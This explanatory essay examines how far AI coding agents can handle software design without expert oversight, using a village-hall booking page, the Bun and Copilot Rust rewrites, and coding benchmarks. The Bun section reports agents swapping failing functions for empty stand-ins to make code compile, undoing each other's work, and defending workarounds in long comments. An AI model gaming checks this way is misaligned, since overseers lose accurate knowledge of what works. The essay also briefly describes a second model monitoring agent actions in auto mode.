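# How far AI coding agents can carry software design without expert supervision, and where they go wrong

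## Coding agents, software design and constraints

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works directly on the user's files, sometimes for hours, before reporting back. Agents have made writing code much less work, but programs still have to be designed. Software design means deciding what parts a program should have, where to store its data, which outside software it should rely on, and what to leave out. How far people can leave these decisions to an agent without expert supervision is an open question.

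Take a village hall that wants a booking page on its website. The hall lets its one room in one-hour sessions during the day and a single long session each evening, and takes about forty bookings a week. The website runs on a single rented server, and a volunteer looks after it one evening a month. The hall's secretary gives a coding agent this brief:

> Add a booking page to our website. Visitors should see which sessions are free and book one. Nobody should be able to book a session that someone else already has. I need to list the week's bookings and cancel any of them. It has to run on our one server. Keep the data in SQLite. Don't install any new packages.

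SQLite is a database engine that runs inside the program using it and keeps all the data in one file. A package is ready-made code that a program brings in from outside. The job is a bounded project, meaning it has a stated goal and limits, and an end that somebody can check.

### How the agent works

A language model by itself only continues text. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that the model is also stateless, meaning it retains nothing between requests, so other software, called the harness, has to store the conversation and resend all of it each time. The harness also offers the model tools, such as reading a file, replacing some lines or running a command. The model requests a tool by writing text in an agreed format. The harness extracts the request, carries it out on the user's machine and adds the result to the conversation. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for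 coding agent users*, summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the cycle Codex follows. The harness assembles a prompt from its built-in instructions, the list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's message. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message to the user without requesting a tool.

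Suppose the booking page already exists but lets two visitors book the same evening. The repair might follow the pattern of a worked example in Anthropic's *Agent loop*. The model first sends a request to run the test suite, a set of automatic checks on what the program does, and the harness returns one failure. The model then requests the booking code and the failing test, edits the code, and reruns the tests, which all pass. Finally, it writes a sentence reporting the fix and makes no more requests. Building the whole page from the brief repeats this cycle dozens or hundreds of times.

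The run stops when the model produces a message of a certain form, which reflects only the model's own estimate that the work is complete. Users can also cap the number of cycles or the money spent, or they can state a goal. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a second model then checks the goal each time the first one tries to stop, and sends it back to work if the goal is unmet. Anthropic recommends goals with a number in them, such as a count of passing tests. "All five booking tests pass" fits that advice, but "no more machinery than a village hall needs" is much harder to put into a form that a checker can apply.

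Agents are also limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can handle in one request. It has to hold the instructions, every file the agent has read and the output of every command. When it is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic, in *How Claude Code works*, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may then disappear, and advises users to put lasting rules in a context file, a text file called CLAUDE.md that the harness reloads. The secretary's ban on new packages, typed once at the start, could therefore drop out of a long run. A context file keeps the rule where the model can see it, which is necessary for the model to follow it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

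### What design adds to writing code

IEEE's reference page *Software Design* defines design as "defining the architecture, components, interfaces, and data structures" of a system so that it meets its requirements. Design comes between finding out what a system must do and writing the code.

Some of these decisions for the booking page are about how to divide the code. The code that checks whether a session is free could be part of the code that draws the page or separate from it. Other decisions are about storage, such as whether to keep bookings in one table or several linked ones, and about dependencies. A calendar package would save some work now, but the volunteer would have to keep it up to date for years, and the secretary has already ruled it out.

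The remaining decisions are about what to leave out. Payments, user accounts, reminder emails and a second room are all plausible features, but the brief includes none of them. Programmers' slogan for leaving such features out is "You Aren't Gonna Need It", or yagni. *Yagni* (Fowler, 2015) describes four problems with ignoring it: building the feature takes work, something more useful is delayed, the extra complexity makes every later change harder, and a feature that turns out to be needed may have been built the wrong way and require repair.

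*The Cost YAGNI Was Never About* argues that developers should still avoid building structure before they need it, even though coding agents nearly eliminate the effort of writing it. Beck, who coined the phrase YAGNI, had a language model write out the argument for other models to learn from. Building structure early commits a project to a guess before the facts are known. Even if the guess is correct, the project loses the freedom to choose later and spends money sooner without benefiting sooner, and it does so however easy the code is to write.

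A real objection is that some changes take far more work later than they would have at the start. Fowler concedes this but thinks such cases are rare, an impression he doesn't back with a count. He also exempts work that makes code easier to change, since the slogan applies only to added complexity. In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison says that good code does only what the project needs and should not make future changes much harder than they have to be. When these demands conflict, choosing between them takes knowledge of the particular project.

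### What the brief contains and what it leaves out

A requirement is something the software must do. A stated constraint is a limit on the design given in the brief or instructions. An unstated constraint matters just as much to the project but isn't in them. The village hall example has all three.

| Kind | At the village hall |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Show free sessions; take a booking; refuse a session already booked; list the week's bookings; cancel a booking |
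| Stated constraints | One server; SQLite; no new packages |
| Unstated constraints | About forty bookings a week; one volunteer, one evening a month; the site's existing forms show errors at the top of the page and record them in a single log file |

The secretary can check a requirement by using the page. Checking a stated constraint means looking beyond the page, for instance at the list of installed packages, but the checker knows from the brief what to look for. The brief gives no such guidance for an unstated constraint. The secretary left out the forty bookings a week, for example, because everyone on the committee knows the figure.

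Whether a choice counts as a design decision or a requirement depends on the point of view. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK v4*, a standard guide to software engineering, gives the example of an architect choosing a system's overall structure, which is a design decision to the client but a requirement to the team building one piece of the system. SQLite at the village hall is a similar case, because the volunteer chose it but the agent receives it as a fixed limit. *SWEBOK v4* also cautions that many requirements are tacit, and that engineers have to work to draw them out even from cooperative people.

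An agent could recover some of what the brief lacks. It could learn how the site handles errors from the existing code, if it read the right files and treated the pattern as binding. It would have to ask for the number of bookings, which isn't in any file. Böckeler writes that programmers absorb a team's conventions and aims over time and apply them without being told, whereas an agent has no organisational memory and cannot tell which conventions a project depends on and which are just habit.

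The missing number would settle much of the design. According to SQLite's guidance, any website with fewer than 100,000 hits a day should work fine on it, and its developers call that figure conservative. Forty bookings a week, even at fifty page views each, come to fewer than 300 hits a day. SQLite lets only one writer into a database file at a time, but a write usually holds its lock for a few dozen milliseconds at most, so the hall's new bookings would lock the file for roughly two seconds a week. SWEBOK uses the term "perfection point" for the level of performance beyond which more brings no benefit, and even the simplest booking page already exceeds that level in capacity.

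### Two designs that pass the same tests

Suppose the test suite for the booking page has five checks, one for each requirement. Here are two programs that pass all five.

The plain design has one table, with columns for the date, the session, the visitor's name and a telephone number. A database rule forbids two rows with the same date and session, so SQLite itself rejects double bookings. A few short functions show the free sessions, add a row, delete a row and print the week. Errors go to the same place as the site's other errors.

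In the elaborate design, a visitor's booking request enters a queue, and the page waits while a separate background program processes it. That program checks a stored copy of the calendar, adds the booking to a permanent log of events and rebuilds the table of bookings from the log. All data access goes through a general storage layer, with one version for SQLite and another for some future database. The system retries failed writes five times, waiting longer each time. A settings file allows for any number of halls, although the village has only one.

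The elaborate design also runs on one server, keeps its data in SQLite and uses only what the programming language already supplies. It meets all the requirements and stated constraints, but it is still a bad design for this hall because it is clearly over-engineered, meaning more complex than the project needs. If the background program fails to restart after a power cut, bookings hang until the volunteer's next free evening. If the committee decides to offer the kitchen as an extra, the plain design needs a new column, a box on the form and a small change to the weekly list. The elaborate design needs changes to the queue, the event log, the stored calendar and both storage versions, plus special handling for old events that have no kitchen field.

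Tests miss the difference because they run the program, and the difference appears when somebody reads or changes it. Parnas (1972) gave an early example in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, which compares two designs for a program that lists every rotation of a set of text lines in alphabetical order. One design gives each processing step its own module. The other gives each module a design decision to hide from the other modules, such as how the program stores the lines. Both designs work, and Parnas observed that they could be identical once assembled into machine code. But changing how the lines are stored means changing every module in the first design and only one in the second.

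Parnas preferred the design with more carefully separated parts, but he also remarked that the example was too small to need such care, and he treated it as a large project only for the sake of argument. His preference therefore gives little support to the elaborate booking page. A boundary between parts is worth having when the decision behind it is likely to change, and the hall is not expected to need a second database.

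Somebody could write a sixth test that the elaborate design fails, such as one that limits the number of background programs. Only a person who already knew how small the project was would think of it. Tests can enforce a design judgement once someone has made it, but the five booking tests contain none.

A more radical reply is that the elaborate design does no harm if agents, not the volunteer, will do all the later work. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026), a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, takes this seriously. Morris separates external quality, which users experience, from internal quality, the condition of the code, and grants that internal quality matters only through its effect on external quality. Morris thinks it still has that effect when agents do the work, because they too work faster and go round in circles less in well-structured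 code. Evidence from months of code changes could support or weaken this claim.

### Degrees of supervision

People can approve each step a coding agent takes, approve its plan, review the result, or do none of these. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes Claude Code settings that roughly match these options. In manual mode, Claude Code stops for permission before most edits and commands. In plan mode, it explores the project and writes a proposal, and ordinarily cannot edit the code until the user approves the proposal. Another mode lets the agent make edits that the user can review afterwards.

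In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in the user's place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) records that this became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Later versions extend it to every plan. The second model looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, so a needless queue passes. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, and such a question might have brought up the forty bookings a week. The user can still read the finished code, so auto mode amounts to no supervision only when nobody does.

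The degrees of supervision differ in how much of the design they show the reviewer. Someone approving each step of the elaborate booking page sees a long series of small edits, most of them reasonable on their own. Someone reviewing the plan would see the background program in a single line, before any code depends on it. Someone reviewing the result sees everything at once, but by then it is awkward to throw away. Some users now use the harness to determine when the work is finished. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026), a programmer's account of that practice, describes how another machine checks the work when the model reports that it is done, whereas previously a person would have started reviewing at that point. Morris would instead have people improve the instructions and checks that shape the edits, and leave the individual edits alone.

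All of this determines when a person checks the work, but not what that person knows. The secretary could approve every step without recognising that the queue is a mistake, which would leave the design with almost no supervision.

Whether an agent can finish a project and whether its design suits that project are separate questions. A working page and five passing tests provide most of the evidence needed to answer the first. The second depends on the forty bookings, the volunteer's one evening a month and the conventions of the existing site, so two programs with identical test results can deserve opposite verdicts. The question to investigate is how much of a bounded project's design people can hand to an agent, and with how much supervision, before the agent returns a program that works but no longer suits the project.

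## How large a project agents can finish when the target is fixed

Many of the largest programs that coding agents finished in 2026 were copies of working programs, made to behave the same way but usually written in a different programming language. Copying avoids much of the difficulty of the village hall's booking page, because nobody has to work out what to build. But the copies are good evidence of how much work agents can get through and how well that work holds up.

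### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and includes a package manager, a test runner and other developer tools. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory by hand. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because its code released memory twice, too early or not at all. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

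*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ported Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner supervising. The Zig program had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is an insider's account of the company's own model, though it is unusually frank.

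The old code and its test suite fixed the target. Every Zig file was to have a Rust counterpart that did the same thing. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against either version. On Debian Linux the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. The port had to pass the suite without Sumner skipping or deleting any tests.

Sumner made the large decisions before the agents wrote any Rust. One was to move from Zig to Rust rather than enforce a stricter style guide or move to C++. Another was to port everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. The third was to keep the architecture, so that the result would read like a mechanical translation, and leave improvements for later. Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the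 discussion into a porting guide. Agents also produced a second document on how long each piece of memory should stay in use. Sumner read both documents, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

The agents worked in loops in which one wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers were told to assume that the code was wrong, and they never saw the first agent's reasoning. Up to 64 agents worked at once. None of the first draft worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves before turning to the tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

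The agents did make one structural decision. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately, to make compiling faster. Crates cannot depend on one another in a circle, and parts of the Zig code did. Sumner tried to remove these circular dependencies beforehand but did not fully succeed, so agents decided where the affected code should go and moved it. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's history, describes a short program the agent wrote for this, which sorts 96 crates into tiers from basic utilities up to the top-level runtime. According to Sumner's log, the agents had already added more than 700,000 lines earlier that day, although the analysis places this planning before the first line of Rust. This was design work, but with much less freedom than starting a project from scratch, because the agents were rearranging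 a complete draft and had to stay as close as possible to the Zig original.

Two minutes into the port's main run, agents sharing a folder began undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when Sumner asked for all the crates to compile, agents replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins and began writing long comments to defend workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within hours. The count of compiler errors alone would not have revealed these problems, because it improved steadily throughout.

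The tests missed other faults. By July the team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one) and had fixed them all. In one case, an agent had used a placeholder block size of 64, with a comment that the real value would come later. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, which is fewer than some real projects have. Almost 1.4 million checks failed to catch the placeholder. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig version.

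Outsiders found further problems. *Rust on My Bun*, a forum post, cites a complaint in Bun's issue tracker that the new code fails basic checks by Miri, a tool that detects violations of Rust's memory rules. According to the complaint, even code that Rust classes as safe could break those rules. Memory safety was the reason for the port. Sumner replied, in effect, that the clean-up is still under way. Miri now runs automatically on a growing share of the code. About 4% of the code is in blocks marked unsafe, and Sumner expects that share to fall.

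Still, the port works. Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In one test that builds the same project 2,000 times, memory use reached 6,745 MB in the Zig version and 609 MB in the Rust version.

### GitHub's Copilot rewrite

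GitHub took the opposite approach to a similar job, rewriting the runtime for its Copilot agent, in effect the harness, from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the new version at 800,000 lines of production code and considers a rewrite of that size to have been unaffordable before agents.

GitHub moved its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust in pieces. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes that developers submit for review. A standard interface called N-API lets a TypeScript program call compiled Rust code, so finished Rust parts could run alongside the remaining TypeScript. GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. The running product therefore served as the target, and each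 new part had to fit where the old one had been. This approach required the temporary joining code that Sumner had wanted to avoid.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, supported by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, examines how much of the coverage was hype, since headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. Tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for, so that sum excludes everyone's wages and the labour of reviewing the code. Reading all the new code would have meant reviewing about 55,000 lines a week, so the team probably also relied heavily on automated tests.

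Rewrites on this scale used to have a terrible reputation. Engineer's Codex recalls that in 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make, but it lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies now rewriting major products. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar project at Microsoft, which moved Copilot Cowork's runtime from Python to Rust while the service was live.

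### Benchmarks that ask for whole programs

Companies choose which rewrites to publicise, and they are less likely to publicise the failures. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and includes the failures in the results. The research group Epoch AI developed the benchmark MirrorCode with METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In MirrorCode, an agent has to re-create an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program any number of times with any input, but it has no internet access. The 25 target programs include interpreters, compression tools and cryptography software.

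To solve a task, an agent must write a program that produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides about a third of them so that an agent cannot just store the expected answers. The new program is scored on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, so an agent cannot pass by submitting a wrapper around the original.

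In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 re-created gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. This took 14 hours and cost $251, while Epoch AI thinks an unaided engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions still failed one of 2,001 tests, on a niche command for editing dates. On another task, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600.

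*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) gives the wider results from July. At least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and four more programs had a run that scored above 99%. Opus 4.7 also re-created pkl, a configuration language of 61,000 lines. The models did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

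Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark quotes an estimate that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The Decoder reports that every model still fails on the most complex tasks. That is consistent with the eight programs no model solved, but pkl shows that size alone does not explain the failures. Epoch AI now runs a leaderboard for only the medium and large programs, with a much bigger budget, so newer scores there are not comparable with the 56%. Epoch still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

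The targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models solved some programs without showing signs of it and failed others despite showing signs. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, although Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helped.

NL2Repo-Bench, from December 2025, gives agents no existing program to copy. In each of its 104 tasks, the agent receives a document describing a Python library and an empty folder, and has to produce a complete library that installs and runs. The result is scored with the original library's own tests. Even the strongest agents passed fewer than 40% of the tests on average and rarely got a whole library right. Common failures were stopping too early, losing track of the overall structure, and writing files that did not fit together.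 It is unclear how much of the gap between these results and MirrorCode's comes from the lack of an original to copy, because the models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also weaker and several generations old.

### What a time horizon measures

METR is better known for its time horizons, which express a model's ability as a length of time. METR records how long skilled people take over each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks. The model succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

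p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit. Stronger models have come out since, so the estimate understates what agents could do by the end of the year.

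The hours are the time a person would need, and an agent may need far less. They measure how much work a task contains, not how many decisions it leaves open. A person might spend two days translating a small program into another programming language, or two days working out how a village hall should take bookings. The translation is easy to score automatically. The right booking system depends on what the committee needs, so that task is much less likely to appear in a set that a computer has to mark. If a booking page did appear, the plain and elaborate designs from the village hall would both count as successes.

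Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks are closer to design than a port is, but a Claude model judged whether each had succeeded. The record of a session shows whether the code ran and whether the user seemed content. It leaves out facts that nobody mentioned, such as the hall's forty bookings a week, so the judge lacks them just as the agent did. The judge may also share the agent's bias toward elaborate solutions.

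A change in the mix of tasks can also change the success rate. If Claude succeeds at 80% of the easier open-ended tasks and 20% of the harder ones, and doesn't improve at either, the overall rate still rises from 26% to 74% when the easier tasks go from 10% of the total to 90%. A shift that large is unlikely in six months. Staff may well have handed over harder work as they came to trust the model, in which case the rate understates the improvement. It isn't possible to tell from the rate alone whether the mix became easier or harder.

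People who judge results against their own needs can be harder to please. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This finding concerns a research group's work, not software design in particular.

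### From rewrites to new designs

Even if agents can port half a million lines in 11 days, a booking page of a few hundred lines may not be trivial for them, because the two jobs leave different things undecided.

| Job | Where the behaviour comes from | Where the structure comes from | Tests available to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | The old program | The old program, apart from the split into crates | The full existing suite |
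| MirrorCode | The old program, which the agent can run but not read | The agent | About two thirds of the tests |
| NL2Repo-Bench | A written document | The agent | None supplied |
| Village hall | A short brief with gaps | The agent, within three stated constraints | None supplied |

If the hall already had the plain booking page in an old language and the secretary asked for a port, the agent would carry over the single table, the rule against double bookings and the shared error log. It would not add a queue, because the original had none. Nor would it need to know about the forty bookings a week, since whoever wrote the original had already taken them into account. But if the hall had the elaborate version, a faithful port would reproduce the queue, the event log and the settings for any number of halls, and it would pass every test. A successful port is therefore almost no evidence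 of whether the agent would have chosen the right design itself.

People who run such projects have noticed how much the results depend on the target. In February 2026 one engineer used agents to build vinext, which reproduces 94% of the programming interface of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, in about a week for roughly $1,100. According to *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, a wiki entry on the project, its creators listed four preconditions, starting with a well-specified target, and thought the approach would work much less well if any one of them were missing.

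MirrorCode is the best reason to think that the inference has some value. Its agents cannot read the old code, so they have to invent a structure for the whole program, and for gotree that structure had to support 40 commands over 14 hours of work. An agent that could not organise a program at all would have got stuck, so this is evidence that agents can design something workable. However, the agent could settle any doubt about behaviour by running the original program. An agent building a console emulator has a similar advantage when there is a precise reference to check it against. Also, only output counts towards the score, so an agent could build gotree with ten times the necessary machinery and still get full marks.

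Scores are lower on a benchmark that grades design. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests models on changes to existing open-source projects and grades both design and correctness. These changes are far smaller than the Bun port. In October the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Cognition sells its own coding agent. The score also doesn't separate design faults from code that fails, so the missing points can't all be attributed to design. Still, the results suggest that a model that can handle enormous ports can fall short on much smaller jobs when it is graded on more than output.

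Agents have also built very large programs without an existing one to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that began as an empty repository and reached about a million lines in five months, with Codex writing even the first context file. But three engineers directed Codex throughout, over roughly 1,500 pull requests, and they could make any decisions that an existing program would otherwise have settled. The village hall's secretary, by contrast, has written one paragraph, and the agent has to turn that into a plan.

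## How an agent turns a brief into a plan

The secretary's brief for the village hall is 60 words long and leaves out many details that a plan for the booking page has to settle. The secretary wants the page to show which sessions are free but doesn't give their times. The secretary also has to be able to cancel bookings, and the brief doesn't explain how the site should distinguish the secretary from a visitor. An agent has to decide the session times and how to identify the secretary before it can write a working page.

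An agent typically turns a brief into a plan in four steps. First, it reads the brief and then the website's files, which may fill some of the gaps, for instance if an existing page lists the hall's hire times. Second, it guesses whatever is still missing. It might assume hourly sessions from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., which would wrongly split the hall's one long evening session. Third, it picks the technology. The brief specifies the database, but the agent still has to choose a table layout and a way for the secretary to log in. Finally, it divides the work into tasks: create the table, write the booking functions, build the public page, build the secretary's page, and write the tests.

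Whether an agent asks the user questions depends a good deal on its harness. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness whose main agent can pass work to specialised helpers, including one that writes detailed plans and one that asks the user questions, such as which database or login method to use. By contrast, the benchmark *VISTA* (2026), which has agents build apps from mock-ups, instructs them that no user is available and that they should "pick the most reasonable option silently and proceed".

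### Five ways agents make design choices implicitly

*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents make architectural decisions in seconds, in bundles, and without recording their reasons. It identifies five mechanisms from a survey of six tools in early 2026.

| Mechanism | How it settles part of the design |
|---|---|
| Model selection | Different models write differently structured code, so switching models can change the design even if the brief stays the same |
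| Task decomposition | When an agent gives separate files to separate sub-agents, the way it splits the work also draws the boundaries between modules |
| Default configuration | Without explicit rules from the developer, the agent falls back on habits from its training data |
| Scaffolding and autonomous generation | A template comes with its framework, database and login system already chosen; an agent that builds a whole project from one prompt settles all of these at once |
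| Integration protocols | The tool determines how the program connects to outside services, either through a shared standard or through connections written directly into the code |

The model, the split into tasks and the defaults would matter most for the booking page, since the website already exists and needs no outside services.

Defaults are the easiest of these to measure. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) gave three Claude models open-ended requests that named no product, such as "add feature flags" (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). *What Fable Actually Chooses*, from their firm Amplifying, repeated the test on two newer models, with 810 responses from each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code instead of using an outside product in 11% of its choices, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 21.4%. Asked to add caching to a small Python service, Sonnet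 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate data server. Fable 5 wrote a small cache inside the program and explained that a program running as a single process needed nothing more.

Fable 5's choice would suit the village hall better, but the reasoning behind it was partly guesswork. Nobody had told the model where or how the service would run. It inferred that the service would run as a single process because the project had no Redis and no database. In another case, it built its own login system because Supabase, the outside service it would otherwise have used, needed an account that only the user could create. It based that decision on what it could set up during the session, which may have little to do with what the project needs.

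Amplifying sells this kind of benchmark to software vendors, its tests used small starter projects, and Fable 5 is no longer the newest Claude model. But Amplifying found that the preferred product changed with the type of project in 13 of 20 categories. This is consistent with *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), which found that agents follow the conventions of each programming language when choosing ready-made code. Agents seem to choose what is usual for the kind of project they can see. That is often a good choice, but an agent would make the same one for a hall with forty bookings a week as for one with four thousand.

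### One chatbot from three prompts

To illustrate how much the prompt matters, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times at its default settings, changing only the prompt. The simplest prompt asked for a chatbot that answers product questions from a list of frequently asked questions, and Claude Code wrote 141 lines of code in two files. Another prompt asked for replies as structured data, with a check that each reply had the right format, which took 472 lines in four files. The last prompt asked for a chatbot with three tools, for searching a knowledge base, looking up a customer's account and handing over to a person. Claude Code wrote 827 lines in six files, including a loop to run the tools and an SQLite database.

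This is a position paper, and Konrad and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, not proof. They ran each prompt once, with one tool. The prompts also ask for different things, which is a bigger problem. A chatbot that looks up accounts does more than one that answers from a fixed list, so at least some of the extra code comes from the extra requirements rather than the wording. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts already contain architectural expectations, and propose repeating the test with less prescriptive ones.

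An agent can also add features that the prompt doesn't mention. As the paper summarizes it, the prompt for structured replies requires a format check but doesn't ask for retries. Claude Code added code that retries after a bad reply, waiting longer each time, and that produces a substitute reply if the retries fail. Both additions may be sensible, but the person who wrote the prompt didn't choose them and would have to read the code to find out about them.

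A short phrase can also commit a project to a lot of extra software. If the secretary added "visitors should be able to cancel their own bookings", the program would need to know which booking belongs to whom. That requires user accounts, or private links sent by email, which need a mail service. Konrad and colleagues call a dependency like this fundamental if it holds however good the model is, and contingent if better models could make the extra software unnecessary, as may happen with the code that checks a chatbot's replies.

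### Two programmers' accounts

In January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, described giving Claude Code a problem that Google had been working on since the previous year, a system for coordinating many agents. Dogan said that Claude Code generated within an hour what the team had built. Dogan later explained that the prompt was three paragraphs long and contained no confidential details, and that the result was a "toy version" that built on existing ideas and still needed work (both quoted in Willison, 2026).

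Dogan also said that Google had several options and that not everyone agreed on them. Some of the year therefore probably went into deciding what to build, and generating code for an hour would not have resolved that disagreement. Someone who has followed such a debate can also include many design decisions in a three-paragraph brief without noticing. Dogan advises sceptics to try an agent in a field where they are already expert, so that they can judge what it produces.

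A February 2026 post on the programming blog jmmv.dev describes a plan that looked better than it was. The blogger, an experienced programmer, wanted to remove personal data from the visitor records of a small web service. The first prompt was too vague, and the blogger threw the result away. After a much more detailed prompt, Claude Code wrote a plan and carried it out in about eight commits (saved batches of changes), each with a sensible description, tidy formatting and new tests.

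The boundaries between the commits were meaningless, however, so dividing the work had achieved nothing. The agent also added features the blogger hadn't asked for, duplicated and misplaced code, and left logic incomplete. The blogger needed about seven more rounds of prompts to get a decent result, then merged all 15 commits into one. The blogger thinks a better prompt would have helped, but doubts it would have been enough.

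Planning went much better on another job in the same post. A colleague had said the blogger's idea would take six months to implement, but the blogger thought a basic version needed only about 200 lines of code. The blogger spent 20 minutes writing what amounted to a small design document, with examples and expected results, and Claude Code produced a working demonstration ten minutes later.

Both successes were demonstrations, and in both the person writing the prompt already had a good idea of the design. The disappointing plan was for code meant to last, inside an existing program. Two anecdotes aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered. Both also predate Claude Fable 5, so newer models may plan such work better.

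### Anthropic's advice on unknowns

Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), by staff member Thariq Shihipar, treats bad plans mainly as a problem of missing information. Shihipar uses "unknowns" to mean the differences between what the user has told the agent and the situation it works in. Whenever Claude meets an unknown, it has to act on its best guess about what the user wants, and longer jobs contain more of them. Claude often falls back on industry practice that may not fit if the instructions are too vague, but it may follow overly specific instructions even when a change of course would be better.

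Some unknowns are things the user hasn't worked out yet or has never considered. The secretary, for example, may not have thought about the legal duties that come with storing visitors' telephone numbers. Others, which Shihipar calls "unknown knowns", are facts so obvious to the user that they would never write them down, such as the forty bookings a week.

Shihipar's remedy is to have Claude interview the user before it writes any code. The suggested prompt tells Claude to ask one question at a time and prioritize "questions where my answer would change the architecture". For the booking page, "How many bookings do you take in a week?" should come well before "Should visitors see a calendar or a list?" The number of bookings could rule out the queue and the background program, while the choice between a calendar and a list affects only one part of the page. The order matters because a volunteer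 may answer only the first few questions carefully.

After the interview, Shihipar asks for a written plan that begins with the decisions the user is most likely to change, such as the data model, and leaves mechanical work until the end. Some unknowns still emerge only during coding, so Shihipar has Claude keep a file of notes, take the conservative option whenever it has to depart from the plan, and record the departure. This is one employee's practice with the company's own model, and the guide doesn't measure how much it helps.

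Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that the model can also plan too much when a task is ambiguous. It suggests telling the model to act once it has enough information, leave settled decisions alone, and recommend one option instead of surveying them all. The model should pause only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, or input that only the user can provide. The weekly number of bookings is such an input, but the model will ask for it only if it recognises that the design depends on it.

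These two pieces of advice are compatible if the questions come at the start. The same prompting guide recommends giving Fable 5 a hard task and having it work out the scope, ask clarifying questions and then do the job. For unattended runs, though, it suggests telling the model that the user can't answer and that it should go ahead with any reversible action. Nearly every design decision is reversible in the sense that somebody can rewrite the code later, but a table layout is hard to change once the rest of the program depends on it.

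### Experiments with clarifying questions

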